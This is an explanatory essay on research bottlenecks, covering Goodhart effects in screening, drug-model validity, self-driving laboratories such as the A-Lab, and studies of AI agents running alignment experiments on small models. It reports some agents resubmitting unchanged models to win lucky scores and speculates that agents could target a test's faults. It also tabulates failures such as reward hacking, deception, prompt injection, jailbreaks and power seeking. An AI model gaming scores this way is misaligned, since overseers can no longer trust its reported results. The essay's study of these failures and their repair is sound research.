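Repeated rounds carry a risk that a single screen doesn't, because errors build up and make the candidates less and less like the ones used to measure ρ. In the ten-round example, the winner's score rises by about 7.7 while its true value rises by only 3.8, so about half of the apparent progress is error.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes between two problems. In "regressional Goodhart", the top scorer is still the right choice, but its score exaggerates how good it is, as when the top scorer among 100 candidates scores 2.51 but is worth 1.25. In "extremal Goodhart", optimisation pushes candidates out of the range where score and true value were correlated. This problem may show no sign under weak optimisation, then appear as the search gets stronger.

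A designer who sees the scores can also look for a test's faults on purpose. In the illustration above, a laboratory had to try about 1,000 random candidates to find one by chance. An AI agent might suspect the fault after a few rounds and aim for it. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents did something similar when they resubmitted unchanged models to try for a lucky score. Better thinking can therefore lower ρ as well as improve the candidates, depending on what the agent is trying to do. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the related point that AI systems are trained to optimise at best a proxy for the real goal, and that with heavy enough errors, optimising harder goes from useless to harmful.

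Companies can protect themselves by holding back a test that nobody optimises against, as Chen and colleagues did with their unseen benchmark. Such a test helps only if its errors differ from those of the tests in use. It also becomes less reliable if people keep using its results to choose methods.

### How to estimate and improve validity

Scannell and colleagues compare predictive validity to dark matter because it seems to explain a lot but can rarely be measured directly. Companies don't give rejected compounds to people, so they never learn how many would have worked. Even among the compounds they do try, the correlation is misleading. If a test has ρ = 0.5 across all candidates and a company follows up only the top 1%, the correlation among those will be about 0.18, so the company might throw out a useful test as nearly worthless. It also takes hundreds of candidates to tell a correlation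 of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence.

A test's pass rate is no substitute for its validity, ρ. *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools* (Mellnik and Scannell, 2025) modelled a drug trial with a 39% chance of success at every value of ρ. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.2 made a successful drug 18% more likely to be profitable, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 added only 1.5%. The gains shrink this sharply because the trial passes so many drugs that it already catches nearly all the best ones at a ρ of 0.8, unlike a screen that has to find one candidate in 10,000.

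Since direct measurement is so hard, Scannell and colleagues recommend judging a test by how much of the relevant biology it reproduces and whether its procedure and outcome measure match those of the eventual trial. They also recommend checking for good basic experimental practice, such as random assignment and adequate samples, and considering the test's "domain of validity", the range of cases for which its results should hold.

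A test can fail because of its procedure, as happened in stroke research. In 19 animal studies of the drug tirilazad, the median delay between the stroke and the treatment was 10 minutes, but in the failed human trials it was five hours. Cancer research provides an example of a narrow domain. For decades researchers tested drugs on fast-growing cells, and the drugs they found worked well against a few fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but much less well against most others.

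Scannell and colleagues argue that experts should state their judgement as a number with a range, such as a correlation of 0.7 that might be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. A score of "4 out of 5" can mean different things to different people. Where enough drugs have already been through human trials, a company can also calibrate a test by running those drugs through it and comparing the scores with the results in patients. Both methods take time. For Alzheimer's disease, Scannell and colleagues estimate that an expert would need several weeks to adapt one set of criteria, and then a week or two for each rodent model.

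High-throughput drug screening became useful against hepatitis C once researchers had a good test. Scientists isolated the virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells, so they had no practical way to test drugs against it. A decade later, researchers built "replicons", cut-down versions of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves reliably in cell cultures. Replicons reproduce less of the virus's biology than a full infection does, but they reproduce enough to test drugs, and they gave a far clearer signal. Companies used them in high-throughput screens and developed drugs that cure the disease.

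The incentives to build such tests are weak. A company can patent a new molecule and keep most of the profit, but the benefits of a better test spread quickly to its competitors. Scannell and colleagues suggest that companies share the cost. Several of these researchers, including Scannell, have a commercial interest in the subject. Scannell's consulting clients include firms that sell screening and disease models.

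### Were the good disease models used up?

Scannell and Bosley use the model to explain Eroom's law. They suggest that the best laboratory models of disease led to good drugs, which later became cheap generics and left little reason to use those models again. For example, models of stomach acid secretion produced drugs that treat ulcers very well. Poor models produced few good drugs, so the diseases remained uncured and researchers kept using those models. The average ρ of the models still in use would then fall over time, and even a small fall could cancel huge gains in speed.

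Scannell and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. They cite a study of about 15,000 pairings of a drug mechanism with a disease, in which some acid-reducing drugs succeeded very often and cancer drugs rarely did. That fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that some diseases are harder than others and have both worse models and fewer good drugs. Both explanations predict the shift towards riskier diseases that Riccaboni measured, so the shift doesn't favour either one.

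Scannell and colleagues' most striking case is antibiotics. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested probably no more than several hundred dyes in infected mice and found the first sulfa drug. Around the end of the century, GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 high-throughput screens of up to 500,000 compounds each against isolated bacterial proteins, and found no broad-spectrum antibiotic good enough for clinical trials. The best-of-N formula can reproduce this contrast. With ρ = 0.8, the expected value of the best of 200 compounds is 2.20, while with ρ = 0.2 the best of ten million reaches only about 1.06. But Scannell and colleagues chose 0.8 and 0.2 for illustration, and nobody measured them. GlaxoSmithKline also had the harder goal of finding drugs that work against many kinds of bacteria, and its compound collection was poorly suited to antibiotics.

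Infected mice were still available in the 1990s, so even taken at face value, the case doesn't show that good models ran out. Companies had switched to a faster test that didn't measure whether a compound can get into a living bacterium and stay there. This supports a different claim by Scannell and colleagues, that the industry sometimes traded validity for speed without realising how much validity it was giving up. That claim has better support than the idea that good models were used up. Showing that they were would require estimates of how ρ changed across the industry between 1950 and 2010.

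## What has limited laboratories that run their own experiments?

A self-driving laboratory uses each result to choose the next experiment, unlike a drug screen. Machines run most of the research loop, so it is easier to see which part slows down the rest. The best-documented example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the United States, which makes inorganic materials by mixing powders and heating them until they react.

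### One sample through the A-Lab

Each sample starts with a target, the compound the laboratory will try to make. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) took their targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. They searched for compounds that calculations predicted to be stable but weren't listed in several collections of experimental results. Of these, 146 also looked stable in air, and they picked the 57 whose ingredients were easy to get.

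For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures proposes up to five recipes. It finds known materials similar to the target and uses the same kinds of ingredients, much as a chemist would. A second model suggests a temperature. A robot then weighs out the powders, mixes them with ethanol and small ceramic balls for nine minutes, and dries the slurry in a crucible. A robotic arm loads the crucible into one of four furnaces, each of which holds up to eight samples. The furnace heats slowly to 300 °C, then faster to the chosen temperature, and stays there for four hours.

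After the sample cools, another arm takes it to be ground up and then to an X-ray machine, which scans it for eight minutes. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on how their atoms are arranged, so each material gives a characteristic pattern of peaks. A neural network uses the peaks to estimate which materials the powder contains. Another program checks the estimate by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a calculated pattern until it fits the measured one as closely as possible. If the target makes up more than half of the powder, the A-Lab counts the attempt as a success and moves on.

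If the first recipes fail, a learning algorithm designs the next ones. It is based on the assumption that powders react two at a time, and it records which pairs react and what they form. It can then skip recipes already known not to lead to the target, which removes up to 80% of the possible recipes for some targets. It also prioritizes routes whose last step releases a lot of energy, because steps that release little tend to be slow. For one calcium iron phosphate, it avoided intermediates that left only 8 millielectronvolts per atom to drive the last step and found a route that left 77, and the yield rose by about 70%.

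The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. Its X-ray machine needed eight minutes per scan and could in principle have done 180 scans a day, so it was probably idle most of the time. Heating the samples took much longer, with the slow warm-up and four-hour hold alone lasting over six hours. Four furnaces, each heating one batch of five samples a day, would produce about the same number of samples as the lab tested.

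### What worked and what failed

Only 30% of the A-Lab's recipes produced their target, but it made 36 of the 57 targets at least once. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36. The learning algorithm added the other six and improved the yield of three more. Most of the success therefore came from what chemists had already published.

The A-Lab failed to make 17 targets, and four more results were unclear. Slow reactions blocked 11 of the 17. In one case an ingredient evaporated before it could react, and in another the sample melted and formed a glass instead of a crystal. Three failures probably came from errors in the calculations, in which case the targets may not be stable. The calculations had already ranked the last target as less stable than its competitors.

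Slow reactions are a physical limit, but the A-Lab's software made the problem worse. Chemists deal with slow reactions by heating samples longer or hotter, or by grinding them again halfway through, and the A-Lab's algorithm couldn't choose most of these options. When the researchers reground some failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, two more target materials formed.

### Did the A-Lab discover anything?

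The original article, published in *Nature* in November 2023, reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon objected on social media, and then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others in a full re-analysis. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the 36 samples that the original article classed as full successes, which are not the same 36 as in the corrected count. They found four kinds of error:

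| Error | Samples affected, out of 36 |
| --- | --- |
| The calculated X-ray pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The compound was already known | 3 |

Many samples had more than one error, and only one had none.

The most common error is mistaking an ordered version of a well-known disordered material for a new compound. Two metals in a crystal can occupy fixed, alternating positions (ordered) or share the same positions at random, as in an alloy (disordered). The error can happen because the Materials Project lists only ordered structures, since disorder is hard to compute.

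When the A-Lab tried to make Mg₃NiO₄, for example, its robots combined the right elements in the right proportions, but the product was a mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for years. The predicted ordered crystal should produce an extra X-ray peak near 21°, and the A-Lab's sample has no such peak. The two oxides can mix in any proportion, and the spacing between atoms shrinks steadily from 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The sample's spacing was 4.203, about a quarter of the way along, which corresponds to three parts magnesium to one part nickel.

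In other cases the measurement couldn't have settled the question. One target containing magnesium and copper should differ from its disordered counterpart by a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°. Some targets combine metals that scatter X-rays almost equally, so ordering them hardly changes the pattern. Repeating such scans would not help, because the error is systematic.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They accepted that three of its compounds matched the predictions, but other researchers had already reported all three.

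Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023 with extra data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World (2024), he agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". That aim is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it doesn't support a claim of discovery.

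In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, with the other four inconclusive. They dropped one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also explain that "new" had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science.

The critics were therefore right about discovery, but the number of successful syntheses depends partly on what counts as success. In the corrected article, partly disordered versions of a target count, which removes many of the objections about order. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they don't present their own fits as final. But they could match many of the patterns to known materials or mixtures of them, and a pattern that matches the target could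 still come from those materials.

The A-Lab's robots mostly worked. Equipment problems averaged about 3.9% over a year and a half, and people could fix them without stopping the rest of the laboratory. The laboratory failed at interpreting its results, and the problem began with the choice of targets. The analysis software took each target's expected pattern from the same database that had supplied the target, so a database with no disordered structures could cause the same error in both choosing targets and interpreting results. The experiments took 17 days, and the correction came more than two years after the article, although the pace of academic publishing probably accounts for much of that delay.

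### How many experiments can good choices save?

Researchers often judge self-driving laboratories by their acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments needed by a reference method / experiments needed by the laboratory's algorithm

The factor compares how many experiments random search and the algorithm need to reach the same measured performance. If random search needs 120 experiments to find a catalyst of a given activity and the algorithm needs 20, the factor is six. The factor doesn't measure time, so a laboratory with a factor of six and very slow robots could still take longer than a chemist to find the catalyst.

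The usual algorithm is Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses the model to predict the results of untested conditions and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. It then picks an experiment that looks promising or that would reduce the uncertainty.

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, collected 33 acceleration factors and reported a median of six, with a range from 1.3 to 100. Their list does give a median of six, but it mixes very different kinds of evidence:

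| Where the data came from | Number of factors | Median | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New physical experiments | 7 | 18 | 2.5 to 56 |
| Simulated searches through past results | 19 | 5 | 1.3 to 100 |
| Computer models of materials | 7 | 7.4 | 1.3 to 25 |

The physical experiments have the highest median, but there are only seven, and three come from the same line of work on the toughness of small structures. Two of those three, 18 and 56, come from the same study and differ only in the performance the search had to reach. Adesiji and colleagues found that fewer than half of the studies of self-driving laboratories reported any such comparison, and laboratories with disappointing results may be less likely to make one.

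The bigger problem is that the reference method in 25 of the 33 cases was random search or an evenly spread set of experiments, neither of which uses earlier results to choose the next experiment. The median factor against random search alone is five. Chemists don't choose experiments at random, but only two of the factors involve people, and both are 1.3. One compares people with random search. The other compares experts with an algorithm in a simulated search for the best temperature, where the experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten.

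The algorithm may do much better when there are more variables to adjust. In a simulated search with ten variables, 50 expert chemists used their knowledge to get 15% higher yields than the algorithm over the first five experiments. Systematic learning put the algorithm ahead on average by the fifteenth experiment, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

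The acceleration factor corresponds to k in the extended version of Amdahl's law, where k is the factor by which better thinking reduces the number of experiments. In the earlier example, where thinking took 60% of a project's time, infinitely fast thinking would make the project 15 times as fast if k were six, but only 3.25 times as fast if k were 1.3. The speedup therefore depends heavily on whether six is the gain over experiments chosen by a competent scientist or over experiments chosen at random.

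An acceleration factor also leaves out what is learned when a failed experiment rules something out. *Return on Experiment* (2026) proposes dividing the information gained from an experiment, for example the reduction in a model's uncertainty, by all the resources the experiment used. This measure is closer to what a research group wants to know, although a model can become more certain and still be wrong.

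### Batteries and bottles

Argonne National Laboratory in the United States built a self-driving laboratory to find solvents in which the charged molecules of one type of battery last a long time. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard it was to find a suitable measurement. Better solvents take longer to test because the molecules break down more slowly in them. The team's most trusted method, which tracks the charged molecules directly, took four months of instrument time to test 15 combinations.

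The team tried two other methods before settling on one that measures how fast the colour of a solution fades. Two machines could then handle 768 samples a week. The colour gives less information about the chemistry than the slower methods do, but the team accepted that in order to test more samples. They also had to keep out air, find plastic plates that the solvents wouldn't dissolve, and correct for droplets that distorted the readings.

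In the end, obtaining the chemicals limited throughput. The study used about 150 of them, and the researchers had to buy more than half, often from small suppliers, and remove dissolved gas from each by hand. The acceleration factor over a well-designed random trial was only two to three, and it fell as the untested chemicals ran out. The team stopped while it was still finding good solvents, because each new one took too much effort. Robertson and colleagues warn that automation can even increase tedious manual work, since someone has to keep the robots supplied.

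### Laboratories run by language models

Since 2025, researchers have put large language models in charge of more of these decisions. In the simplest test, the system mixes dyes until the mixture absorbs light in a specified way. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes six unattended runs of 48 mixtures each, in which a language model matched the target in fewer tries than Bayesian optimisation did. Few research problems are like this one, where each try takes minutes and the result needs no interpretation because the measurement is itself the goal.

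In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a language model set up and supervise Bayesian optimisation instead of choosing every experiment itself. Over five days and 23 experiments, their system raised the yield of a chemical reaction from 30% to 59%, at a lower cost than a campaign directed by people. A technician still had to confirm that each vial was in the right place. In another task, the system noticed and corrected a measurement fault and came close to its target, but concluded that it probably couldn't reach the target with the available ingredients, a limit that better thinking could not remove.

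The largest of these projects paired OpenAI's model GPT-5 with an automated laboratory owned by Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. They tested 36,000 mixtures in six months and cut the cost of a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram.

The laboratory ran a very large number of tests, but most of them belonged to six rounds of design and feedback. A reaction usually took 20 hours, so six in a row would take only five days. The reactions therefore account for little of the six months, although the laboratory couldn't run all of a round's plates at once. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and bought new ones that GPT-5 suggested. They also had to make the measurements usable. At first, results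 for identical mixtures could vary by more than 40%, and changes to the stock solutions brought the typical variation down to 17%.

The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained internet access, analysis software, more detailed data and an article describing the previous record. But the team had also improved the DNA and the cell extract by then, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better reasoning. OpenAI says the cost of ingredients becomes the limiting factor at this scale.

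The project's screening test was also an imperfect guide to the final result. GPT-5's mixtures were screened in tiny wells, but the record was for small tubes, where more oxygen reaches the reaction. Among the six best mixtures, the one with the highest yield in the wells, 0.78 grams per litre, came fifth in the tubes. Six preselected mixtures with noisy readings aren't enough to establish how well the two tests agree in general. Still, the team needed the slower tube test, which people did by hand, to find out which mixture was cheapest.

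### Do the models learn from their experiments?

Möller and colleagues describe another group's search for a catalyst, with 25 variables and a budget of 160 experiments. The human team spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning. A language model needed about one hour and ran experiments at twice the rate. By Amdahl's law, the rate would roughly double if thinking had taken half of the human team's time and everything else stayed the same.

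But the model concentrated on a narrow set of mixtures and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The people explored more widely, and their best catalyst was more active on average than the model's best catalysts from two runs. This is only one comparison, but it is useful because both sides had the same number of experiments, so the difference came from how they chose them.

It is also unclear whether language models use their results at all. Gupta and colleagues, as summarised by Möller and colleagues, shuffled the measured outcomes before showing them to the models. Performance hardly changed, which suggests that the models were relying on what they already knew. In searches for genes that affect cells, however, *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) found that every language model it tested did worse without the results, although a system trained specifically to learn from feedback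 still did better than the language models. Differences in models and tasks may explain the disagreement, which matters because a laboratory that ignores its results gains nothing from running experiments in rounds.

Noise makes it harder to choose what to measure next, because a model has to decide whether to test something new or repeat a promising measurement. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) reports that language models divide their measurements badly in this situation. Its original instructions didn't explain that the models would be scored on the true value of their final choice, a flaw the study went on to examine.

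Automated systems can interpret experimental results well when the signal is clear. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg, 2026) describes a language model that interpreted the results of reactions involving organic molecules and flagged the failed ones. Chemists confirmed its readings. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that a change in a molecule's composition tends to be obvious, whereas an inorganic solid can keep the same structure when some of its atoms change. The A-Lab worked with inorganic solids, which made its results unusually hard to interpret automatically.

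### More hypotheses than tests

Most scientists don't have a self-driving laboratory, but many now use AI to think of things to test. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise treats how to validate AI-generated ideas as the most urgent question for science funders.

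The survey fits what happened in the laboratories, but more hypotheses aren't necessarily more useful. If AI mainly adds weak ideas, the scarce input might be the judgement to discard them, which is a form of cognition. The survey also relies on scientists' own impressions, and a quarter of them reported the opposite trend.

The most common limits in the laboratories were physical: furnaces, slow reactions, scarce chemicals and the people who prepared them. Many of these restrict throughput, so more equipment or staff would ease them. But waiting weeks to learn whether a solution decays sets a minimum cycle time, unless someone finds a faster test that predicts the same thing. Poor choices wasted experiments, as in the catalyst search, but the laboratory could still measure which catalyst performed better. Measurement limits did the most to undermine people's conclusions, because the A-Lab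 could count a known material as a discovery and carry on to the next target.

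## What have AI agents achieved when they ran alignment experiments themselves?

An AI agent with access to a GPU can run the whole research loop for alignment experiments on small models. This avoids most of the physical limits on self-driving laboratories, such as the need for furnaces, solvents and people to load robots. Researchers at Anthropic published two studies of such agents in 2026. In April, Wen and colleagues gave a team of agents one open problem and a single score to raise. In August, Chen and colleagues had agents repair ten known failures of small language models.

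### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Wen and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model takes the place of the human supervisors. The weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The goal is for the stronger model to perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

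The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, writes as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's performance, "student" is the strong model's performance after training on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is its performance after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 75% of the time has a PGR of 0.75. A student that copies all of its teacher's answers, including the errors, scores 0, so to score higher it has to learn from the labels without reproducing all of their errors.

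Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. With the made-up accuracies above, the student would be right 64.6% of the time at a PGR of 0.23 and 79.4% of the time at 0.97.

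Each agent worked in its own isolated environment with no correct labels. It sent predictions to a server that returned a score, and it shared its findings and code with the other agents. One of the simple methods they produced scored 0.68. It trained the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. A more elaborate method scored 0.93. It searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that separated better replies from worse ones, and gave more weight to labels that agreed with the pattern. It then adjusted the student so that its verdict didn't depend on the order of the two replies. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful research directions to fail.

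The comparison with people is uneven. Two researchers working eight hours a day would put in 112 hours in a week, about a seventh of the agents' 800, and these two tuned existing methods instead of inventing new ones. Nobody knows what they would have achieved in 800 hours. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so they were partly selecting methods on the test set, and their result of 0.97 is probably too high.

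### Did the methods work elsewhere?

Testing a method on data that played no part in the search is a better check. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on two new tasks, judging whether mathematical answers and pieces of code are correct. They retuned the settings but did not change the methods. According to Anthropic's April announcement, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained judgements, which are much less accurate for code.

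The result on mathematics makes it unlikely that the 0.97 was just a product of repeated submissions. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, they gained only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right, partly from how strongly the student prefers one reply to the other, and then trains the student on the corrected labels. Sonnet 4, as the student, had preferences too weak to correct the labels much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured these preferences badly, because they asked the model for a one-letter answer without letting it reason first.

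Anthropic's announcement calls the method used in this trial the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report, that method had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The trial is therefore little evidence of how the 0.97 method would do on a production model. It does show how a method can depend on a feature of the models it was developed on.

### Ten failures, half an hour each

Chen and colleagues gave their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a broader set of problems. The models to be repaired had between 2 and 7 billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and a team of five agents could search for up to 48 hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the study, reported these results:

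| Failure | What the model does | Methods proposed | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows is false when under pressure | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it handles | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
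| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 221 | 26% |

The highest score came after the fewest attempts and the lowest after the most, so the difficulty of the problem mattered more than the number of attempts.

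Chen and colleagues have since removed "reliably" from the title and limited its claim to "well-characterized" failures. They also added "largely" to their claim that the methods preserve the models' general ability. The weaker wording is justified. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, although each fall was small enough to be noise on its own. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall about once in 1,000 times. The results aren't fully independent, because some of the failures share a model, but the pattern still suggests that the methods do reduce instruction-following.

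The improvements carried over to other tests. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then held open-ended conversations with the models using Petri, an auditing tool that grades the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. This is stronger evidence than the April study offers, because nobody had used the Petri results to choose the methods. But the largest model in this test had 14 billion parameters, which is still small.

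### Against 28 human researchers

The human researchers in the August study had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, and spent up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

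The researchers never saw a result, so they couldn't correct a badly chosen setting or find out that their method had harmed the model. The scoring made this worse, because a method that fails on even one benchmark gets zero, and a first attempt is likely to fail on at least one. At least one human idea scored above zero and passed the check for lost ability on only four of the seven failures, and on those four the agents needed 8.6 hours.

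The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and noise alone gave the scores a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

Anthropic's August announcement says that agents closed 85% of the deception gap, while people closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. When the announcement compares the agents' best method with the best human proposal, the agents' lead on deception shrinks to 20%.

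The agents' clearest advantage is cost. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent's use of its model and $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, plus the GPUs, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. A laboratory could reasonably pay for 150 attempts by agents, but it would never pay for 150 proposals by people. The experiment doesn't show that the agents have better ideas, however. Testing that would require letting the human researchers see their scores and try again.

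### A checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8

Small open models are convenient to study, but a company needs to align its own next model, which may be more capable than the agents doing the work. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on repairing an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through training. Sonnet 5 scores slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on a general index of AI capability, 156 against 158. The checkpoint had received some alignment-related training, but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release.

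The agent had to reduce all ten failures together, and Chen and colleagues rejected any attempt that made one of them significantly worse. They also rejected attempts that made the model refuse harmless requests more often or show more awareness that it was being tested. To keep each round quick, they let the agent create training data but not invent training methods. The agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

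The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples, taken from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison favors the agent, because it had only ten failures to fix, while production training has to cover much more. The agent was also searching for a high score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally undergo. Still, a slightly weaker model completed most of a measurable alignment task on a stronger one in two and a half days, whereas the April trial on Sonnet 4 had produced no significant gain.

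### Did the agents need human ideas?

Chen and colleagues found that agents reached similar scores whether they started from a human-written idea or chose their own direction, which suggests that a lack of good ideas was not the agents' main limitation. The comparison covered 30 runs of each kind. In the runs that started from a human-written idea, the agents had to implement it faithfully first, and could then change or abandon it.

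Giving agents several different human ideas didn't help either. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues ran seven teams with no human idea, seven whose five agents shared one idea, and seven whose five agents each had a different idea. The teams with five ideas tried more kinds of method at first, but this extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts as the agents copied what was working. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, though the difference could have been due to chance.

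Across the ten main runs, the variety of methods stayed roughly flat or declined slightly while scores kept rising. About 80% of the final score came in the first quarter of a run. To force originality, Chen and colleagues also tried letting agents train only methods that an AI judge found surprising enough. The resulting methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. When tested with Petri, a method produced under this rule was much safer than an ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

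The April results seem to support the opposite conclusion. Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that inspect a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. Another team of nine, given no directions, soon settled on a few similar approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions, and finished with a PGR almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.7. The team with directions reached 0.97.

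Several differences between the two studies might explain this. The August agents had a newer model and a survey of earlier research, which may already have given them enough options. Their human-written ideas were also specific, and specific ideas did badly in April too. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of detailed ideas in advance, agents made much less progress than with vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and agents kept using computing power on them when they would otherwise have moved on after the first bad result. So a rough direction may help where a detailed plan doesn't. But the August result deserves more weight, because it compared 30 runs on each side, while the April comparison involved one team of each kind.

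Access to other people's and other agents' results may matter more. Chen and colleagues reran the search on sycophancy with parts of the set-up removed:

| What the agents could use | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 23.3% |
| Everything except each other's results | 17.1% |
| No internet and no literature survey | 20.7% |
| Literature survey but no internet | 29.4% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than these gaps, so the table is only suggestive. Wen and colleagues similarly noticed while developing their system that their agents did best when they could browse all the team's findings as local files, and worse when they had to search a database by keyword.

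The literature survey also complicates the finding that human ideas didn't help, because every August run, with or without a human-written starting point, drew on published work by people. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model to favour one answer over another. The comparison shows that eight more hours of a researcher's thought helped little when the agents already had the literature, but not how the agents would do on a problem with no literature.

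### Can volume make up for taste?

Anthropic suggested in April that many cheap experiments might make up for weak research taste. The agents' success in directions that experienced researchers had dismissed supports this. Wen and colleagues add that if people judge taste only by results, it is debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity. For example, estimating the probability that each label is correct may sound elegant but do worse than simply training a model on its own outputs.

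Other results in the two studies suggest that trying more methods helps little when they are all of the wrong type. Chen and colleagues restricted what agents could try on sycophancy. With ordinary supervised training, which teaches a model to reproduce example answers, the agents closed at most 6.0% of the gap using public data and 4.5% when they could build any data they liked. The run with free choice of data proposed more methods than any other and finished last. When Chen and colleagues also allowed agents to train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, the figure rose to 18.7%. With no restrictions it was 26.4%. However, these results cover only one failure in one small model, and the agent that repaired the Opus 4.8 checkpoint reached 65% by changing only the data.

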